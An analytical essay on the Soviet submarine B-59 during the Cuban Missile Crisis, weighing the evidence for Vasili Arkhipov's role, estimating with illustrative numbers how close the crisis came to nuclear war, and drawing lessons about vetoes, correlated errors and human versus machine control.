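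Good intentions might not have been enough to prevent escalation, though. American nuclear forces were at DEFCON 2, one step short of war, and according to Ord the United States had plans only for a full-scale nuclear war. Khrushchev could not have explained the attack, because he would not have known why it happened. According to Stern, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its coded messages to Moscow by commercial telegram, which could take eight to twelve hours. Ord's strongest evidence for escalation is Kennedy's public promise of a "full retaliatory response", but that promise was about missiles launched from Cuba, so Kennedy could have treated a torpedo in the Atlantic differently without breaking his word.

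Even a general war might not have been an existential catastrophe. The main argument that it would have been rests on nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Tegmark cites a simulation in which a full-scale war between the United States and Russia cools much of their farmland by about 20°C for two summers, and by about half as much a decade later. He acknowledges large uncertainties about how much smoke would rise and how high. The simulation also assumed modern arsenals, so it is only a rough guide to 1962. And humanity might eventually recover even from a war that killed most people.

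Ord warns that treating the chance of nuclear war as the chance of human extinction is "a large and needless exaggeration". He puts the chance that the crisis would become a nuclear war with the Soviets at between 10 and 50 per cent, but the existential risk from all causes in the twentieth century at about 1 per cent. For both estimates to be right, the chance that a war in 1962 would be an existential catastrophe can have been at most about 10 per cent if the chance of war was 10 per cent, or about 2 per cent if it was 50 per cent.

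### An example with numbers

The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that Savitsky did give the order, and that without Arkhipov there was a 0.3 chance of it standing. If it stood, there was a 0.5 chance that the crew fired the torpedo and it worked. After that there was a 0.5 chance of an American nuclear reply, and after the reply a 0.4 chance of general war. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied:

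0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.03

The result is a 3 per cent chance of general war, although none of the four steps looks especially unlikely. This figure assumes that Arkhipov was not there to refuse. If the chance that Savitsky gave the order was only 50 per cent, the figure falls to 1.5 per cent.

| Change to the example | Chance of general war |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The order would almost certainly have stood (0.9 instead of 0.3) | 9% |
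| Kennedy and Khrushchev would probably have stopped the exchange (0.1 instead of 0.4) | 0.75% |
| All four figures halved | About 0.2% |
| All four figures set at 0.8 | About 41% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of more than two hundred, and the evidence doesn't firmly exclude either. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Radchenko says it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen. Yet he endorses another historian's judgement that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small", which is itself a vague estimate. Writing the numbers down lets people see which step they disagree about.

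A 3 per cent chance of nuclear war is still a large risk. Kennedy told his press secretary that a mistake in the crisis could kill 200 million people, and a 3 per cent chance of that equals six million expected deaths. Small risks also accumulate. Ten independent episodes with a 3 per cent chance each would give about a 26 per cent chance of at least one war. In Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, the engineer Martin Hellman makes the same point about yearly risk, since 0.1 per cent a year comes to roughly 10 per cent over a century.

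Someone could think B-59 was unlikely to start a nuclear war, or reject the Arkhipov story entirely, and still think the crisis of October 1962 was extremely dangerous. Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three, and even", and his adviser Paul Nitze put it at 10 per cent. Neither knew about the submarine's nuclear torpedo. Ord's own estimate is based mainly on the danger of an American attack on Cuba, where the Soviets had more than 90 tactical nuclear warheads.

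### Luck or caution

Martin Sherwin, a historian who had served in an American antisubmarine squadron during the crisis, called luck the "indispensable ingredient" in its peaceful end. He thought the world escaped nuclear war because "a random selection process" had put Arkhipov on B-59. Plokhy also credits "sheer luck", and counts a signal officer getting stuck in a hatch as part of it.

Theodore Voorhees, the lawyer whose book Stern was reviewing, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled the important decisions, never meant to fight, and were almost bound to settle. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, Voorhees (2023) compares nine published accounts of B-59 and concludes that nobody deserves to be called "the man who saved the world" and that good luck does not explain the outcome. In *"On the Brink"—Really?*, Tertrais (2017) makes a similar argument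 about other nuclear close calls and credits the prudence of the people in charge.

The leaders' caution would have mattered a great deal after a torpedo exploded, but it could do very little before then, because Savitsky could not reach Moscow and Kennedy did not know Savitsky had a nuclear weapon. Voorhees answers that Savitsky had received the American signalling procedure and could presumably tell a signal from an attack, but the captains' denials make that doubtful. Sherwin has the better case on this point, because nothing Kennedy or Khrushchev decided that evening could have restrained Savitsky.

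But Sherwin overstates how random the restraint aboard B-59 was. The brigade had deliberately spread its staff among the four boats, so chance decided only which boat got Arkhipov. His calm, if Leonenko is right, was what a navy hopes for from a senior officer. Sherwin also wrongly claims that in every version the torpedo would have been fired without Arkhipov, whose own version contains no order to fire it. The blocked hatch is a much better example of luck. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, has argued that individuals often prevented disaster in nuclear close calls by disobeying protocol. Arkhipov doesn't fit that pattern, because no witness describes him disobeying anyone.

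Captain Joseph Bouchard, who wrote a major study of naval operations in the crisis, shared Orlov's later view that an accident was the greater danger. He told Burr and Blanton that the "biggest danger" was something like a torpedo launched by mistake, and he knew of real cases, including an accidental launch by an American frigate in December 1983. Such an accident would bypass the first step of the argument, because there would be no order for Arkhipov to stop. Even a conventional torpedo running towards a destroyer could have started a fight in which Savitsky had a much better reason to use the nuclear one. If Orlov and Bouchard are right, the example above leaves out the likelier way for disaster to start, and praising Arkhipov's judgement does nothing to reduce that risk.

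### Why surviving near misses says little about the risk

Counting past cases may not settle how near a miss it was. One side cites a long list of close calls, and the other responds that none of them ended in war. In *How Dangerous?*, an essay on "nuclear alarmism", Gavin (2020) stresses that no state has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, through decades of crises and wars.

That record is less reassuring than it looks. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 47 per cent chance of avoiding one for the 75 years to 2020. The same record would also fit a risk a hundredth as large. Survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from the cases that survived it, is also a problem. A war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count close calls, so anyone able to count them will find that humanity survived them all, however high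 the risk was.

The number of close calls is no better a measure. It depends on what governments and veterans disclose (the B-59 incident drew little attention outside Russia until 2002) and on how loosely people use the term. A long list could mean that the weapons are badly controlled, or that the controls keep working under strain. Tegmark is right that close calls show P to be above zero, but a longer list would not establish its value, which he says nobody knows.

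## Single points of failure and the human veto

In the best-known version of the story, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire its nuclear torpedo. Savitsky and Maslennikov voted yes, and Arkhipov voted no. This reported consent rule would have given Arkhipov a human veto, a recognised power to block an action by withholding consent rather than by persuading others. Ord's book and the Future of Life Institute's award both rely on the rule. Anyone who wants to copy the safeguard needs to know whether it existed and whether it stopped Savitsky.

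### Where the consent rule comes from

The story published in July 2002 did not yet include a vote. *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (Isachenkov, 2002) summarised Mozgovoi's new book for the Associated Press. According to the book, only the defence minister could authorise the use of a nuclear torpedo. Mozgovoi added by telephone that Savitsky was the only one of the four commanders to consider using a weapon without authorisation.

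An account of the vote appeared that October in the Washington Post's report from the Havana conference. In *40 Years After Missile Crisis, Players Swap Stories in Cuba*, Sullivan (2002) wrote that, according to Orlov, the submarine could fire with the approval of three officers, and "two wanted to shoot, the third said no". The quoted words are Sullivan's, not Orlov's. Sullivan doesn't name the three officers or explain who made the rule.

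Other coverage of the conference differed. Lloyd wrote in the Boston Globe that a cooler-headed officer persuaded the captain to wait for instructions from Moscow. The New York Times, in a report reprinted in Euro-Cuba News' *Missile Crisis Special (1)* (2002), said the captain relented after conferring with other officers. A Daily Telegraph article in the same collection does give the rule and the two-to-one split, and also describes a fierce, shouting debate. But its reporter was writing from Washington and quoted the Post, so the article is probably not independent evidence. Blanton, who had organised the conference, took questions online a few days later. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), he said that Arkhipov "calmed the captain down" and didn't mention a vote.

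Orlov may well have described a vote in Havana. But in Orlov's printed account, Savitsky consults two officers before he surfaces, and there is no vote or rule requiring their consent. A reporter could easily have turned a consultation among three men into a requirement that all three agree. As a radio-intercept officer, Orlov also had no obvious need to know the rules for firing a nuclear weapon. No other witness from B-59 whose account is quoted here describes a vote.

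Later writers disagree about what the rule was. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) gives the usual account, that every boat needed three officers to consent, but calls the details controversial. The EA Forum post *Arkhipov & the submarine B-59's missile* says that only B-59 needed three and the other boats needed two. Arms Control Wonk (2010) says the three officers privately agreed that, if they could not reach Moscow, they would decide for themselves. Such an agreement would have let them bypass the existing safeguard, so it would not have been a safeguard itself.

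The best support for the rule comes from Savranskaya, who has interviewed several of the veterans. In an article on the National Security Archive's website (2022), she says two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order before anyone could launch the torpedo. Her opinion deserves weight, but she doesn't say in the article what she bases it on.

### Other evidence on who could fire

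The National Security Archive reported in 2012 that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack "hulled" them, meaning breached the hull above or below the waterline. Huchthausen's book contains a similar instruction, in an imagined conversation between admirals. Drent found this less credible than Mozgovoi's rule about the defence minister, partly because one of the captains in Huchthausen's book later opens his secret orders and reads rules that match Mozgovoi's. Both authors had interviewed that captain. The spoken and written orders may have differed, which would have left each captain to decide which to follow.

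The only written instruction that a participant quotes is the one Arkhipov read out in 1997, and it concerns conventional weapons. Dubivko, the captain of B-36, also reports control from Moscow. His *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* describes sealed envelopes that he could open only on a signal from naval headquarters, and orders to stay ready to use conventional weapons. He hated the radio sessions, which exposed his boat, but didn't dare miss one because he expected the signal to start fighting at any hour.

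The B-130 episode supports the same conclusion. The officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told Captain Shumkov that headquarters had to give permission, and in Burr and Blanton's summary nobody mentions the consent of the political officer, whom Shumkov was trying to impress. But the episode comes from Huchthausen, so it is weak evidence.

These rules could all have been in force at once. A launch might normally have required Moscow's permission, with an exception for a breached hull, in which case three officers also had to agree. But no source describes such a scheme. On the evening of 27 October, B-59's hull had not been breached and Moscow had sent no order to fire. Unless the officers' agreement was the only requirement, even a unanimous vote would not have authorised a launch.

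### A veto or a correction

If Arkhipov did stop Savitsky, he could have refused consent that the rules required, given an order as his superior, persuaded him to change his mind, or shown him that he had misread the situation. Retellings tend not to distinguish between these possibilities.

Peace News describes Arkhipov's intervention as an order. It calls him the overall commander of the four boats and says he shouted down to Savitsky to stop. But the brigade's commander was Captain Agafonov, who was on B-4, according to Dubivko. Arkhipov did have some authority. Drent describes him as sharing command, and in Leonenko's memoir he cancels the captain's dive, which is more than giving advice. National Geographic and Blanton describe him as persuading Savitsky.

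Ketov's version is the most specific. As Savranskaya retells it in the National Security Archive article, Arkhipov called to Savitsky, "calm down, look they are signalling, not attacking, let's signal back". Savitsky turned, saw for himself, and ordered the reply. In this account, the captain changed his mind because Arkhipov had noticed something he hadn't, and nobody overruled him. Ketov was on another boat, but Leonenko also describes Arkhipov noticing the American lamp. The testimony therefore best supports the view that Arkhipov corrected Savitsky, probably helped by his standing, and gives little support to a formal veto.

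An officer with a veto can use it while knowing no more than anyone else, as long as he is unwilling to fire and the others respect the rule. An officer who corrects a mistake needs better information, time to pass it on, and a captain who will listen. Arkhipov had all three on the conning tower, where he could see the lamp and a blocked hatch delayed Savitsky. During the underwater chase, he would have had no lamp to point to, and a veto would have been much more useful. For anyone designing safeguards, the testimony makes a better case for clearer signals, such as a surfacing code that the submarine's officers had definitely received, than for requiring more signatures, as people might if they took the story to be about a veto.

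### The last barrier and the four torpedoes

A single point of failure is a part of a system, human or mechanical, whose failure alone is enough to cause a disaster. People who apply the term to B-59 may mean that Arkhipov was the last barrier to a launch, or that a mistake by the crew of any one submarine with a nuclear torpedo could cause a nuclear explosion.

The claim that Arkhipov was a single point of failure is the weaker one. Even if he was the last barrier, his failure would have done no harm unless Savitsky had already made a mistake. He may not even have been the last barrier. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, according to the National Security Archive (2022). That officer might have objected, as his counterpart on B-130 reportedly did.

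The claim about the submarines would fail if the torpedoes had physical locks that only headquarters could release, but it doesn't depend on what Arkhipov did. The Soviet navy had put nuclear weapons on boats that it could barely reach by radio, and then sent them towards a hostile fleet. Besides the four Foxtrots, Burr and Blanton describe another submarine, B-75, that carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with "any weapons" if the Americans attacked them. The American side had a similar weakness. That Saturday, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent fighters to protect a U-2 that had strayed over Siberia, and did not know that the fighters were carrying nuclear missiles.

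### What a third consent adds

Suppose, for illustration, that each officer whose consent is required has a 20 per cent chance of refusing a mistaken launch, independently of the others. If two officers must consent, 64 per cent of mistaken launches would go ahead (0.8 × 0.8). Requiring a third officer's consent would reduce that only to 51 per cent.

In a real submarine the officers' judgements would not be independent, because they breathe the same bad air, hear the same explosions and are cut off from the same news. Suppose conditions are so misleading half the time that every officer agrees to fire, and the rest of the time each refuses with probability 0.4. Each officer still refuses 20 per cent of the time overall, but extra officers add much less to the chance that someone refuses than they would if their judgements were independent.

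| Consents required | Mistaken launches let through if officers judge independently | If they share the same mistake half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 3 | 51% | 61% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

If officers share the same mistakes, adding more of them cannot bring the figure below 50 per cent. An officer who sees different evidence is worth more than several who see the same evidence, and Arkhipov seems to have been that officer on the conning tower. Shared mistakes are a realistic worry. Two Soviet generals in Cuba ordered the U-2 shot down that day without Moscow's approval, so a second senior officer's involvement did not prevent it.

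Safeguards on one boat also don't reduce the risk on the others. If each of the four submarines had an independent 5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If Arkhipov had reduced the risk on B-59 to zero, the total would still be about 14 per cent. Adding an independent third consent on every boat would cut the risk per boat to 4 per cent and the total to about 15 per cent, while leaving the nuclear torpedoes in port would have cut the total to zero.

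Vetoes can also block justified actions. If officers were as likely to refuse a justified order as a mistaken one, a rule requiring three consents would stop nearly half of the justified orders too. Many people would accept that for a nuclear torpedo. In Leonenko's account, however, Arkhipov cancelled an emergency dive. If the aircraft had really been attacking, staying on the surface could have killed the roughly eighty men aboard.

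### Would any other submarine have fired?

Hendrycks and co-authors retell the story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of how advanced AI could lead to disaster. They state that any other submarine there would have fired. This claim assumes that the consent rule existed, that the political officer had agreed, and that only B-59 carried a senior officer whose consent was also required.

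The last assumption is hard to defend. If Arkhipov's position in the brigade gave him a say over B-59's torpedo, Agafonov, who outranked him, should have had a say over B-4's. At least one other submarine would then also have needed a third officer's consent.

The other crews' behaviour also counts against the statement. Drent reports that American forces held B-36 under water for thirty-five hours, much longer than B-59, and B-130 for more than fourteen. When B-130 surfaced, a sailor on the destroyer *Blandy* pointed a gun mounting at it, and Shumkov prepared to fire torpedoes. Neither boat fired. The comparison isn't entirely fair because both surfaced after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles, and Dubivko knew from his radio sessions that there was no war.

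Hendrycks and co-authors may mean only that B-59 would have fired if Arkhipov had been on another boat. That is more plausible but still much too confident, given the other obstacles to a launch. They could say instead that a launch would have been more likely without him, and the story would still illustrate their concern about catastrophic accidents.

### Arkhipov, Petrov and machines

The story is also an awkward argument for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons or AI. Humans both created and removed the danger on B-59, and no automated system made a mistake. Savitsky misread the signals, and the Americans made them easier to misread. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the *Beale*, recalled in Havana that his crew resented having to use only practice depth charges. According to the National Security Archive article, they packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes, which held the pins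 down until the cardboard fell apart and the grenades went off beside the hull. In the same article, Tom Collina of the Ploughshares Fund, a disarmament group, argues that humans should not have nuclear weapons in a crisis because they are fallible, which is nearly the opposite of the usual lesson.

Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 is a much closer precedent for distrusting machines, because the warning system was wrong. Petrov had reason to doubt it, since it reported only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. He didn't have a veto either, because his superiors could have acted without his agreement. He contributed by correctly judging that the alarm was false.

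Defenders of human control can reply that a second judgement is valuable whether a person or a machine makes the first mistake. Arkhipov asked whether cannon fire from an aircraft was "an armed attack or not". An automated system applying the written instruction would have had to classify the fire from the same flashes and noise. It would probably have done so much faster than Savitsky could get down a blocked hatch, leaving nobody time to notice the lamp.

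The B-59 incident is a good argument for building in a delay and an independent check, but it doesn't establish that a human should make the first decision. A machine that followed the reported oral instruction exactly would not have fired that night, because B-59's hull was intact.
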